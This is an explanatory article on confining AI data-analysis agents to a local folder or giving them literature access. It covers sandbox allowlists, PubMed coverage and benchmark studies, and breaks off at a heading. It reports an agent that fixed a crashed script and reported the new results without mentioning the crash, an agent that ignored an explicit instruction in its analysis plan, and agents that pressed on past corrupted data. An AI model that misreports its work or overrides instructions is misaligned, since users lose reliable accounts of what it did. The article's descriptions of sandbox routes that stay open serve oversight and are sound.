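# Restricting AI analysis agents to local files or letting them search the scientific literature

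## What an analysis agent can know, and from where

An analysis agent is a language model that plans and carries out a data analysis by writing and running code and calling other software tools. The language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a given text. Ordinary software runs the code it writes and returns the results to it. Researchers use such agents on specialist data, such as gene-activity measurements or patient registries. The user has to decide whether to confine the agent to a working folder, the directory of files the user gives it to read and write, or also let it consult published research through databases such as PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

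Whether an analysis agent can search the scientific literature or only read local files affects how often its conclusions are right and how a reader can check them. It also affects what false or hostile text reaches the agent and what private information leaves the local folder. Most of the evidence comes from biomedicine, where these agents have mostly been used and studied.

### The working cycle

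The example used throughout is invented. A research group has tested an unpublished cancer drug, and some patients responded while others did not. The group measured gene activity in tumours from both by counting the RNA copies of each gene. Cells make these copies of the genes they are using, so a high count means an active gene. The working folder holds a table of the counts and a file listing which patients responded. The group asks the agent what distinguishes the responders and how the drug might work.

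The agent lists the files and reads the first rows of each. It then writes and runs a short program, say one that matches tumours to patients and compares the two groups gene by gene. The output is text, such as a table, a few summary numbers or, quite often, an error message because a column has an unexpected name or one patient appears in only one of the files. The agent reads this, corrects the program and runs it again. A long analysis repeats this loop many times. When the output looks complete, the agent writes a conclusion in prose.

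The model itself receives very little of the data. Counts for 20,000 genes in 60 tumours come to 1.2 million numbers. Code processes them, and the model gets some sample rows and the list of top-ranked genes. If the model runs on a company's servers, those extracts are sent there even if the files never move, so restricting an agent to local files does not guarantee that no data leaves the laboratory. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of an analysis product, describes this arrangement, in which large datasets can stay on the laboratory's own machines and the model receives only the context that each step needs.

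### Three kinds of claim

Suppose the agent's write-up for the tumour group contains these statements:

- 214 genes differ in activity between responders and non-responders.
- Earlier studies show that gene A, one of the 214, responds to this class of drug.
- The drug therefore probably acts through pathway B, a chain of molecules in the cell to which gene A belongs.

The figure of 214 is a *computed claim*, meaning that it comes from running code on the files in the folder. Anyone with the same files, code and software should get 214 again, but that doesn't make it the right number. Even if no gene truly differed, testing 20,000 of them at the customary 5% level would flag about 1,000 by chance, so the count depends heavily on how the code corrects for this and on which rarely active genes it drops beforehand. A number that the model writes down after reading a few rows, without running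 code, is not a computed claim, even if it is about the files and correct.

The sentence about gene A is a *reported claim*, a statement about what researchers have published. The counts cannot confirm it because they show only how gene A behaves in these tumours.

The sentence about pathway B is a *combined claim*, a conclusion drawn from both computed and reported claims. It is usually what the user wanted, but it can be false even when both of its parts are true, because the word "therefore" depends on biological assumptions that neither the code nor the earlier studies have established. If the surgeons took the tumour samples before treatment began, the 214 genes may mark tumours that were going to respond anyway, for reasons that have little to do with how the drug works. Gene A might also belong to several pathways.

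### Where the statements come from

An agent can draw on at most three sources: the files in the folder, its trained-in knowledge, and possibly retrieved documents. Trained-in knowledge is whatever the model retains from its training data and can use without outside access. Retrieval means fetching documents during the task and giving their text to the model.

Restricting an agent to a folder takes away only the documents it could otherwise retrieve. The model keeps what it learned in training, which may well have included biomedical papers and textbooks. If asked how the drug works, the agent can write the sentence about gene A without opening a paper. Training also affects the computed claim, though less visibly. The agent can't learn from the files which statistical test suits RNA counts, so it relies on its training to choose one.

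*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026), an experiment on checking biomedical claims, uses different prompts to separate these sources. The model must decide whether the scientific literature supports a claim, contradicts it, or gives too little information to tell. In the "closed-book" condition, the model has no tools, and the prompt instructs it to "rely on your own knowledge" and to cite the PubMed identification numbers of any specific papers it knows. In two other conditions, the model receives abstracts and is asked to base its verdict only on those. In the last condition, it can search PubMed up to four times before answering.

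The closed-book prompt resembles the situation of a folder-only agent asked for references. Without searching, the model can still produce references, complete with identification numbers. In the prompts that supply abstracts, the word "only" is an instruction that a model may follow closely or loosely. The model still has what it learned in training while it reads, even if an access setting blocks other documents.

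An agent with folder-only access can still take reported claims from papers if the user chooses some and saves them in the working folder before the analysis starts. The kind of claim therefore doesn't establish where the agent got it. A reported claim about gene A could come from a saved paper, from training or from a search, and the sentence may look exactly the same in each case.

### What PubMed holds

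PubMed is a free, searchable index of the biomedical and life-science literature. The US National Library of Medicine maintains it, and it has been open to the public since 1996. Each record lists a publication's title, authors, journal, date and, in most cases, abstract (a short summary of the paper). According to the library, PubMed does not include full-text articles, although many records link to the text on a publisher's site or in an archive.

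*A PubMed-Scale Dataset of Structured Biomedical Abstracts* (2026) reports 40,451,610 records in a download of the whole index on 3 May 2026. About 71% of them (28,705,205) had an abstract. For the remaining 11.7 million, an agent that searches PubMed learns little more than the paper's title. Excluding reviews and other items that are not research articles leaves 23,360,953 records with abstracts. NNLM (2026), the library's training network, gives the total as more than 40 million. The figures of 36 or 37 million that still circulate, including on some of the library's own pages, are out of date.

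Full texts are held in a separate archive, PubMed Central, which is free to read and has 11.8 million articles, up from the 10.3 million that *History of Biological Databases, Their Importance, and Existence* reported for 2024. Even if every article in the archive had its own PubMed record, fewer than three in ten PubMed records would lead to a full text there. A connector is a ready-made tool through which an agent queries one outside service, and Anthropic's *Using the PubMed Connector in Claude* explains that the PubMed connector can fetch a complete article only if PubMed Central has it. Otherwise the agent can offer the abstract, if there is one, and a link for the user to follow.

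Suppose the tumour group uses an agent that reads only abstracts, and a paper found 300 genes that respond to the drug class, named four of them in its abstract and listed the rest in a table. If gene A is in the table, the agent will miss it. The agent might then write that no earlier study connects gene A with the drug class, when it has established only that no abstract it found mentions the connection.

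### Three levels of access

With folder-only access, the agent has only the working folder and its trained-in knowledge. With literature access, it can also search one or more databases of published research. With open web access, it can search for and open any public page.

| Level | Files in the folder | Trained-in knowledge | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder-only access | Yes | Yes | None |
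| Literature access | Yes | Yes | Records and articles from research databases |
| Open web access | Yes | Yes | Any public page |

The computed claim about the 214 genes needs no outside source, so an agent at any of the three access levels can produce it. A folder-only agent makes the statement about gene A from its training, unless the user has saved a relevant paper. An agent with literature access can search for studies of gene A and the drug class and attach a record that the reader can open. Because the drug itself is unpublished, the search can find work only on related drugs. An agent with open web access may also find a rival company's press release, a conference poster or a patient forum, and has to judge how reliable each one is.

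Some products do not fit neatly into one row. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) describes a search tool for biomedical agents that covers PubMed, preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review), clinical trial registries and the labels of approved drugs in a single query. That is wider than published research in the strict sense but much narrower than the open web. Claude Science connects to more than 60 scientific databases, several of which hold protein structures or genetic variants instead of papers. "Literature access" is a useful name for the middle row, but two agents that have it may be able to search quite different sources.

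### Why people want one or the other

One reason to give an agent access to the literature is that a model cannot have learned from papers published after its training ended. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that PubMed gains over 1.5 million citations a year, or roughly 4,000 a day. Another reason is the labour of reading. The same article gives an average of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication for a systematic review, which tries to find and weigh every study on a question. Anthropic's tools for the life sciences offer literature reviews and hypothesis development alongside data analysis. The company's account of Claude Science describes one user, Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that target particular tissues. Its scientists had the agent assess possible drug targets for safety and other properties and rank them by criteria learned from the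 firm's own unpublished data. This is a commercial use of a combined claim, though the only account of how well it went comes from the vendor and its customer. The tumour group would have a simpler reason to allow a search, which is to find any paper that already links gene A to this class of drug.

The same group could have good reasons to keep the agent in the folder. The drug is unpublished, and a query that names its target reveals something about it to an outside service. Abstracts about pathway B may also bias the agent towards finding pathway B in the counts, when the group first wanted to know what the counts show on their own. The work is also easier to repeat with local files, which stay the same, while the library updates PubMed daily, as the NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026) notes, so the same search next month may bring back different papers. *Vibe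 Medicine* warns that agents with literature tools may still miss references, misdescribe findings or fabricate citations, and advises users to check every summary against the original source before using it in a publication or a clinical decision. Folder-only access doesn't prevent fabricated citations either, since an agent asked for a reference that isn't in the folder can only draw on its training.

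## How an agent is confined to a working folder

A user can tell the agent in the prompt to use only the files in the working folder, but the model may not follow that instruction. A sandbox enforces limits on which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. If the code tries to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address, the attempt fails, regardless of the instructions in the prompt or whether the model follows them.

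Claude Science runs its analysis code in a sandbox by default, and Anthropic documents the settings in detail. These settings are still changing because the product has been public only since 30 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science changelog* (2026).

### Which files the code can reach

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file. If the program is in a sandbox, the operating system first checks the file's location against a set of rules. The same rules apply to any other program that the agent's code starts. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, both use Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux for sandboxing, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and the software developer Willison (2026).

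According to Anthropic's *Core concepts*, code that the agent runs in Claude Science on macOS and Linux can write only to folders where the user has granted read-and-write access, folders the application provides for its own work, and temporary storage. If the tumour group grants access to the folder with the gene counts, the agent can save a corrected table there but can't overwrite a manuscript elsewhere on the computer. When the agent needs another folder, the application shows a permission card that names the folder and lets the user allow or deny the request.

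The limits on reading are looser. Anthropic designed the sandbox to block reading from the user's home directory, except for granted folders and some of the application's own folders. Outside the home directory, code on a Mac can read most locations that the user's account can read. On Linux, it can read system directories and a fixed set of configuration files. Most of these locations are of no scientific interest, but the application's own folders may be, because code in one session can read the saved outputs of all the user's projects and the saved tool results of all the user's sessions.

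Suppose a member of the tumour group used the agent last week to read about pathway B, and the group now wants an analysis from the counts alone. The new session may still have access to the files saved last week. Claude Science also has an optional memory that carries short facts between sessions. The user can switch memory off for the session, but that does not remove the saved files.

Anthropic warns that the rules on reading files "aren't a guarantee" and advises users not to rely on the sandbox alone to protect sensitive files. Sandbox settings have at times failed to enforce their stated limits, and Willison notes that Anthropic's account of its sandboxes includes risks the company had missed.

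### Which addresses the code can reach

Code in the sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. When the agent's code requests an address, the proxy checks it against the allowlist, the list of network addresses that the sandbox lets through. The proxy forwards the request if the address is listed. Otherwise it refuses the request, and the user may get a permission card asking whether to allow it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this arrangement for Claude Code, and Claude Science works in much the same way.

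Much depends on what the list contains before the user has changed anything. These are the main groups as Anthropic's *Network requirements* gave them in July 2026, all of them on by default:

| Group | Examples of what it covers | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Package management | PyPI, conda, CRAN, Bioconductor, npm, GitHub | No |
| NCBI and NIH | All sites of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, including PubMed | Yes |
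| Genomics and biology | Ensembl, Reactome, KEGG | Yes |
| Proteomics | UniProt, STRING, Protein Data Bank | Yes |
| Literature and citations | Semantic Scholar, bioRxiv, Crossref, OpenAlex, arXiv | Yes |
| Clinical and pharma | openFDA, ClinicalTrials.gov, Open Targets | Yes |

An analysis usually needs software that the agent doesn't start with, so package management lets it add packages, which are ready-made collections of code. According to Anthropic's *Tools and environments*, the starter environment for the statistical language R has only general tools for handling tables and drawing charts. To compare RNA counts properly, the tumour group's agent would probably fetch a specialised package from Bioconductor.

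Even when a user switches off every group that has a switch, the code can still reach GitHub, which hosts much more than software. Docker's *Policies*, part of the documentation for a competing sandbox, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives access to any content on it, including what users post. The group names can also mislead. Switching off "Literature and citations" blocks Semantic Scholar and the preprint servers but not PubMed, because its address belongs to the "NCBI and NIH" group.

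An administrator can disable the sandbox's network entirely by setting `enabled = false` under the sandbox network heading, according to Anthropic's *Configuration file reference*. Package installations then fail, as does anything else that needs the network. Installed packages stay in the environment, so the tumour group could install what it needs first and then disable the network. An organisation can also manage the allowlist for all its members, a control that Anthropic added after the July documentation. A few addresses, mainly file-upload services and similar places where code might send data, stay blocked under all of these settings.

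### Literature search takes another route

These restrictions don't stop the agent from searching the literature. The application runs the model's literature searches and returns the results to it as text. Because the application is outside the sandbox, its connections don't pass through the proxy that checks the allowlist. Anthropic's list of addresses that the application contacts directly includes the NCBI service that answers PubMed queries, Semantic Scholar, Crossref, and Unpaywall, which locates free copies of articles. Anthropic hosts the separate PubMed connector, so queries made with it go through the company's servers.

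An agent in Claude Science therefore has two routes to published work, one through its code and one through the application, and closing either leaves the other open. Anthropic states that the application's own connections "are unaffected" when the sandbox network is disabled. If the tumour group instead switches off the PubMed connector but keeps the default allowlist, the agent can still send the same query to NCBI with a few lines of code.

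Web search has its own setting, `enable_web_search`, and switching it off does not affect literature search, connectors or the sandbox's allowlist. The agent could still search the literature after a group set both lines to `false`, even if a failed package installation reasonably led the group to conclude that the agent had access only to the folder.

The two routes partly overlap. Claude Science comes with what Anthropic calls Featured connectors, and Anthropic's *Connectors and skills* explains that switching off a group on the allowlist also disables the Featured connectors that depend on it. One Featured connector, Literature Graph, searches OpenAlex and arXiv. The PubMed connector isn't a Featured connector and has its own switch.

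To get complete folder-only access, the tumour group would have to disable the sandbox network, switch off web search and the connectors, and block the application's literature addresses at the laboratory's firewall. The firewall can't block web searches separately from the model because Anthropic's servers run them. For these searches, the laboratory's network carries only traffic to and from Anthropic, which the group cannot block without losing the model.

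The separation is useful to a group that wants literature access but worries about its data. The group can keep the literature search while running the code offline, so that no program handling the counts can contact an outside address. Anything the model puts into a search query is still sent outside the group's systems.

### Defaults in other products

Other sandboxes have similar parts but different defaults. Codex starts with the network off for the commands it runs and lets them write only in the current workspace. It asks the user before going beyond either limit. These defaults are much closer to folder-only access than Claude Science's are. But Codex also has a separate search tool, which was on by default according to the May 2026 documentation. The tool returns stored results from OpenAI's index of web pages instead of opening live pages. OpenAI says this reduces the risk from hostile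 text, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. A researcher who reads "network access turned off" in the settings could easily miss that the agent can still get web results.

The cloud version of Codex first runs a setup phase with network access to install software. The agent then works offline unless the user allows network access.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandbox for general-purpose agents, also blocks requests to any address that isn't on its list. The short baseline list in NVIDIA's *Network Policies* covers NVIDIA's model service, the agent's own sites and one package registry, but no research databases. The default tier adds more package sources and, if the user has chosen a search provider, web search. The system shows each blocked request to the operator, who can approve it for the rest of the session.

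Docker runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, and the user picks one of three network policies at first start. "Open" allows all outbound traffic, "Balanced" allows a list of common services for software developers, and "Locked Down" blocks everything, which Docker notes includes the addresses of model providers. Under "Locked Down", an agent that uses a remotely hosted model can't reach it until someone allows the model's address.

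| System | Network for the agent's code | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Science | Package sources and research databases | Literature and web search, through the application |
| Codex on the user's computer | Off | Web search, from a stored index |
| NemoClaw, default tier | Baseline list plus package sources | Web search if the user chose a provider |
| Docker sandboxes | The user chooses among three policies | Depends on the agent inside |

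"Sandboxed" can also refer to different parts of an agent. According to Anthropic, the sandbox in Claude Code covers only shell commands, the text commands that the agent has the computer run. The agent's connectors and its tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox.

### What the model still receives and sends

Under even the strictest of these settings, the model keeps the knowledge it gained in training. A remotely hosted model also still receives extracts from the files, whether or not the sandbox network is disabled, and the amount of text grows as the analysis goes on. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, each request to the model contains the conversation so far, including the user's prompts, the contents of files the model has read, the code and its output, and any connector results. If the agent prints five rows of the patient file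 in its second step and the rows contain names, those names go to Anthropic with that request and probably with many later ones.

Even if a laboratory moves the application to its own server, the model still runs on Anthropic's service. Anthropic doesn't offer to run the model in a customer's own cloud account for Claude Science, and it tells users to keep protected health information (the US legal term for identifiable medical data) out of the product.

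### Secure research environments

Researchers can't send extracts of some data to a company. They increasingly use health records and similar files inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they can analyse the data but not take it away. Internet access from inside is heavily restricted or absent, so an agent whose model runs elsewhere can't work there. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, point out that more permissive licences may let a researcher keep the data on a laptop but often forbid sending records of individual people to outside services. An agent with a remote model could break such a licence just by printing a few rows.

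The alternative is to put the model inside the confined environment as well. This requires an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The strongest of these need equipment that most researchers don't have, so Nixon and colleagues tested eight smaller ones suited to consumer hardware. The larger of the eight need a graphics card with 24 GB of memory or a Mac with at least 32 GB.

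The test material came from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already turned the raw survey files into a clean dataset, and the agents had to reproduce 102 of its variables in 20 tasks. For each task, an agent received the raw files, a description of their contents and detailed instructions. It then wrote and ran code in a closed local environment, three times per task. A variable counted as correct if it matched the researchers' version almost exactly. For categorical variables, this meant agreement in at least 95% of cells.

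The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, got every variable right in 75% of the tasks and, on average, 87.9% of the variables in a task. A guest article by the same researchers, published by DARE UK, a British programme concerned with secure research environments, describes the models as completing tasks "up to 87.9% of the time". That overstates the result, since a researcher who needs a complete dataset would care more about the 75%.

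The weakest model that produced any valid output, Ministral 3 14B, finished 38.3% of the tasks. One smaller model produced nothing usable because it could not follow the format the surrounding software required.

Ministral's errors were hard to see because its code ran without warnings and the variables looked reasonable. But in the income variable, it coded some missing answers as 1 where the researchers used −1. In the researchers' data, people in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.64 lower at 32 than other people, while in Ministral's data their incomes were £10.60 higher. Gemma's dataset gave the same results as the researchers' in all six simple regressions that Nixon and colleagues ran as a check, so its remaining errors did not affect those results, though six simple regressions are not many.

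Knowledge from training probably explains part of the pattern. Most models did well on variables with near-universal definitions, such as body mass index, for which the model can supply the formula itself. No model ever fully completed housing tenure, whose categories are specific to the survey, so the models had only the description in the prompt to work from. Models also did worse on tasks with longer prompts, which mostly reflected more complicated data.

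The best correctness score was 86.2% with detailed instructions, which spelled out the logic for deriving each variable, and 63.1% with brief ones. Much of the disagreement was over how to code missing answers. When the researchers left these answers out of the comparison, Gemma's correctness with detailed instructions rose to 94.4%.

These figures are encouraging for anyone who has to work without a connection, but they come from data preparation, which requires no judgement about what a result means. The study included no remotely hosted model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a research group would lose by running the model locally. The tests ran on university computers, and use within a trusted research environment is still a proposal.

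## What agents get right and wrong with local files alone

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, had an agent prepare a dataset, propose research questions, plan and run the statistics, and write up the results. They chose a dataset with a published analysis so they could compare the agent's numbers with the original ones.

### Repeating a published eye study

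The data cover 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. The original study, in JAMA Ophthalmology, followed patients who had regular injections into the eye over 12 years. It measured how long an eye took to reach 70 letters on a standard eye chart, how long it stayed at that level, and how long it took to decline to 35 letters or fewer. The researchers released the data and their R script.

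Wu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three of Anthropic's products. Chat is a conversation and does not run scripts on its own. Code writes files and runs programs on the user's computer. Cowork has the most freedom and may choose its own programming language and strategy. In each product, the agent worked from three different prompts:

- The first supplied the data and asked for two research questions.
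- The second named the three outcomes and left the agent to write a statistical plan and carry it out.
- The third included a finished plan, which Wu and colleagues had drafted from the original paper's methods section.

Each combination was repeated three times, for a total of 27 runs. Nine produced only questions. The other 18 were full analyses, and 17 of those finished.

The agent received the prompts, the dataset and a description of its columns, but not the original paper or script. Wu and colleagues report no technical block on web access. They also tested what the model knew about the study in separate sessions without any files, and they acknowledge that live web search may have helped it in those sessions. Their results therefore apply to an agent that was not given the papers but may have been able to search for them.

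Some evidence suggests that the agent did not copy the published results. In the sessions without files, the model could state the original cohort size and the main results, but not the dataset's column names or the code. When the agent's own analyses gave numbers that differed from the published ones, its summaries reported the numbers from its analyses.

### What the agent got right and wrong

The agent chose suitable statistical methods in all nine of its own plans. The median times were also nearly identical across the 17 completed runs: 2.03 to 2.04 years to reach 70 letters, 0.54 years at that level, and 8.65 to 8.66 years to decline to 35. These are Kaplan-Meier estimates, which account for patients whose follow-up ended before the event being timed.

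When the agent wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of 5,978. Their code used a strict inequality, such as "more than", where the original analysis also included the boundary value. One of the three Cowork runs had the same wrong total. The mistake was easy to miss because losing 184 eyes, about 3% of the cohort, barely changed the medians and caused no error message. Running the agent again would not have exposed it either, because every Chat and Code run repeated it.

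In five of the nine runs with self-written plans, the agent also reported the effect of starting vision on an unusual scale. The original analysis found a hazard ratio of 1.434 per five letters, meaning that each additional five letters of starting vision multiplied the rate at which eyes reached the 70-letter mark by 1.434. The five runs gave 1.075 because their code calculated the ratio per single letter. The two results agree, since 1.075 to the fifth power is about 1.44, but an ophthalmologist who expected the usual scale could mistake 1.075 for a very weak effect.

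With the finished plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. (Wu and colleagues write that all of them did, but their table lists 5,809 for one.) The plan also included an instruction, with an explanation, to leave the number of injections out of the regression, but every completed run included it. In four of the eight, the hazard ratio for starting vision then fell to between 1.219 and 1.264, while in the other four it stayed close to the published value.

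The least accurate of these runs used Python instead of R. Its code split each eye's follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows of data instead of the original 35,949. This raised the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how often a statistical model correctly ranks two cases by which reaches the outcome first, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judged by its output alone, this model would have looked better than the published one.

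In that run, the agent also reversed the direction of an effect, so that eyes with better starting vision appeared to lose good vision sooner. The agent called the result paradoxical in its write-up and explained it confidently.

A clinician compared the 17 written summaries with the original paper. Eight were satisfactory on every criterion, seven had minor issues and two had serious ones. One contained the reversed effect. The other described the drug aflibercept as better for reaching 70 letters, although the original study found no drug effect on that outcome.

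Even a satisfactory summary was weak evidence of a correct analysis, because three of the eight satisfactory summaries came from runs that had dropped the 184 eyes. The two best plans also led to some of the worst code. One script crashed, and the other included the injection count even though the agent's own plan had excluded it. The agent then corrected the script that had crashed and reported the new results without mentioning the crash.

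### Which errors papers could have prevented

Wu and colleagues did not repeat the runs with a literature search, so the answers in this table are untested inferences from how each error arose.

| Error | Could published papers have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Hazard ratio per single letter | Probably |
| Research questions on familiar themes | Partly |
| Reversed effect, and the claim about aflibercept | They could have raised a doubt |
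| 184 eyes missing from the cohort | Only the original study could have helped |
| Injection count left in the regression | Unlikely |
| Follow-up cut into too many intervals | Unlikely |
| No check of the method's assumptions | Unlikely |

The hazard ratio is the clearest case for letting agents search the literature. An agent can't tell from a table of eye tests that researchers report this effect in steps of five letters, but it can find the convention in papers that use it.

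A literature search could also have improved the agent's research questions. Two graders gave its 18 questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance but only 3.0 for novelty, since many repeated themes researchers had already explored. A search would have helped less with the questions that the data could not answer. Some of these required information that the files barely covered, such as patients' socioeconomic status, and the agent could have found that out by checking the files.

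Papers about other patients would not have helped recover the missing eyes, because a single comparison in the code caused the error. The original study might have helped, since it reports the correct total and the plan drawn from its methods section mostly solved the problem. A group with unpublished data, such as the tumour group, has no such paper. Even a published total is useful only if the agent compares it with its own. The model produced the published figure of 5,978 when prompted separately, but the agent reported 5,794 without comment.

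The injection count is better evidence that an agent can have access to a method and still not use it. The agent already had the published method as a plan, and the reason for leaving the variable out, but its code still included the variable. Finding the same advice in a paper would probably have made little difference.

Published work can also contain faults. Wu and colleagues found that the original analysis violated its regression method's assumption that a factor's effect stays proportionally the same over time. The original script also ignored that two eyes can belong to the same patient. An agent that followed the paper closely would have repeated both faults.

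The agent did not test the assumption in any of the 27 initial runs. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic checks, it carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. The agent evidently could do the checks, so the user could get them by asking, without a literature search.

### Problems whose answers are in no paper

The eye study's results were public, so the model may have been trained on them. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a set of 129 test problems from OpenAI in genetics and related fields, avoids this by using simulated data. Each problem gives the agent an isolated workspace with a short prompt, data files and standard scientific software. The prompt states which quantity to estimate but not how to estimate it.

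Real datasets often allow several defensible analyses with different results, so a grader may mark a sound answer wrong. In a simulation, the designers write the process that generates the data, including the true relationships and the faults an analyst should find. They can then adjust the data until the evidence supports only one answer.

Li and Ho also test each problem with alternative analyses. Small, reasonable differences, such as a slightly stricter cut-off for discarding poor samples, must not change the grade. Plausible but wrong analyses must miss the answer by a clear margin.

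Grading has to accept the result that a perfect analysis of the files would give, because the agent can only see the files. That result can differ from the number the designers put into the simulation. If they set an effect at 0.50, for example, chance variation among the simulated patients might mean that a perfect analysis gives 0.47.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems and estimated that a typical one would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, solved 28.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 31.5% in Pro mode. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%.

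*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives a newer score, with the model solving 37.1% of the problems. The same table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, so the like-for-like gain is about five points, not the eight that the June figure would suggest. In June, OpenAI thought models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, which now looks optimistic. All these results come from OpenAI, which also built the test, although it has given 50 of the problems to Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, for independent testing.

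A PubMed search could not supply the answers because Li and Ho invented the data, so no paper reports the size of an effect in it. The open web does have answers to ten of the problems, which OpenAI has released with worked solutions. Papers could still supply methods, since Li and Ho require the intended solution to use standard or otherwise well-supported techniques, the kind researchers describe in print.

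It is less clear that the agents fail because they lack methods. Lex Flagel, a data scientist at the genomics company Gencove, reviewed some of the problems and found that they were difficult in three ways. Some required knowledge of the subject, such as how ancient DNA decays so that one chemical letter reads as another. Some required the right analytical tool, and others had faults in the data, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels. It seemed to him that most agents failed because of the faults in the data. An agent can learn from a paper that laboratories sometimes mix up samples, but it has to inspect the files to find out whether that happened this time.

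Li and Ho found that agents often notice such a fault but fail to act on it. In the tumour group's data, for example, an agent might write that a sample labelled as male has no Y-chromosome gene activity, which suggests a mix-up, and still keep the sample in the comparison. According to Li and Ho, stronger models differ from weaker ones more in whether they change the analysis in response to these clues than in whether they notice them. A paper describing the usual correction might help at that point, but Li and Ho's scores compare models and levels of reasoning and do not measure what papers would add.

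### Damaged files and decoys

In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) added faults to files to test how agents handle them. The ten tasks are common biological analyses, such as comparing gene activity or identifying the microbes in a sample. The agents worked in a sandboxed folder but also had internet access. The tests are still informative about local files because the faults were in the files the agents received.

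On the undamaged tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every required step, and three other models completed more than 90%. These scores measure completion more than correctness, because another language model graded the work and was told to prioritize finishing the analysis over the accuracy of the results.

When Fa and colleagues corrupted an input file, the agent detected the problem in seven of the ten tasks. In one of the other three, it continued with a gene-activity analysis of obviously implausible values. In another, scrambled sample information led it to a wrong result.

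The agent did not always stop the analysis when it detected corruption. In three of the seven tasks, it reported the corruption and tried to work around it by changing the analysis or downloading reference data. In a fourth, it carried on until a program failed. Li and Ho describe a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. These cases also show a risk of outside access, since an agent that can download replacement material may finish an analysis it should have abandoned.

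The agent avoided the decoys, which were files it should have ignored, in eight tasks and used them in two. In one failure, it selected every file with the same name ending, including the genome of an unrelated organism. In the other, it used a database of viruses to identify bacteria. A paper on the method might have helped the agent choose the right kind of database, but it would have had to look more closely at the folder to exclude the extra genome.

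Fa and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 four times on nine of the tasks with undamaged files. They measured agreement between two results as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. Agreement averaged only 0.43 but varied widely between tasks.

The task most like the tumour group's first step, finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions, scored 0.978. A task that went on from gene activity to identify shared biological pathways scored 0.160. The two tasks used different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the tumour group's list of genes would be more repeatable than a claim about pathway B.

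Fa and colleagues also tested putting roughly 800 to 1,900 words of related but unnecessary background before the task instructions. Completion fell by 28 percentage points on average, and in three tasks, including the gene-activity comparison, it fell from 100% to zero. The agent restated the task several times and stopped without doing the work. Retrieved abstracts could distract an agent in a similar way, although they arrive during the analysis rather than before the instructions.

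The averages from the tests with corrupted files, decoys or added text are uncertain, because each test was run only once per task and one task improved by 75 points with the added text. Newer models may also cope better. GPT-5.2, the model in the repeated runs, solved only 4.9% of GeneBench-Pro.

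## How an agent searches PubMed

An agent with literature access could look up how ophthalmologists report a hazard ratio, or whether earlier studies mention gene A, but only if its query matches the right records. Suppose the tumour group allows PubMed searches and the agent looks for earlier work on gene A. The unpublished drug in this example is a kinase inhibitor, one of a large class of cancer drugs that block signalling enzymes. In the invented queries below, "gene A" stands for the gene's real symbol.

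### From query to abstract

Programs search PubMed through the E-utilities, a set of nine server programs that accept requests in the form of web addresses. NCBI's *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (2010) documents them. Anthropic's PubMed connector uses them too, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Anthropic PubMed Connector*. A typical search goes like this:

1. The model writes a query, and the connector or the agent's code sends it to ESearch, the E-utility for text searches.
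2. ESearch translates the query into PubMed's own search language and finds the matching records. It returns the total number of matches, the translated query and a list of PubMed identification numbers.
3. A second call sends those numbers to EFetch, which returns the titles and abstracts.
4. The abstracts enter the model's context, the text it receives with its next request. The model can then answer, search again or ask for the full text of a paper.

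The model receives only what these calls return. According to Anthropic, each connector query in Claude Science appears in the conversation as a code step that the user can expand. The tumour group can therefore check the exact words of the search.

### Why a full sentence fails

Suppose the agent sends its question as a sentence:

`Has anyone reported that gene A predicts response to kinase inhibitors in tumour biopsies?`

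PubMed ignores stopwords, very common words such as "that" and "in". It looks up the remaining words and phrases in its translation tables and splits any phrase it doesn't recognise into separate words. According to the April 2021 edition of the National Library of Medicine's *PubMed User Guide*, PubMed then joins the concepts with AND, so a record must match all of them.

An abstract that answers the question might begin "High gene A activity was associated with sensitivity to kinase inhibitors". The search would miss it because the record doesn't contain "anyone", "reported" or "biopsies". The word "anyone" alone would rule out nearly every abstract. If a search finds nothing, PubMed may try again without the field labels it added, but it still looks for each term.

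The agent gets a count of zero and may conclude that nobody has studied the question. A shorter query avoids the problem:

`gene A AND kinase inhibitors`

A record now needs to match only the gene and the drug class. The agent can judge from the abstracts whether a paper is about prediction, biopsies or something else.

### Subject headings, synonyms and misspellings

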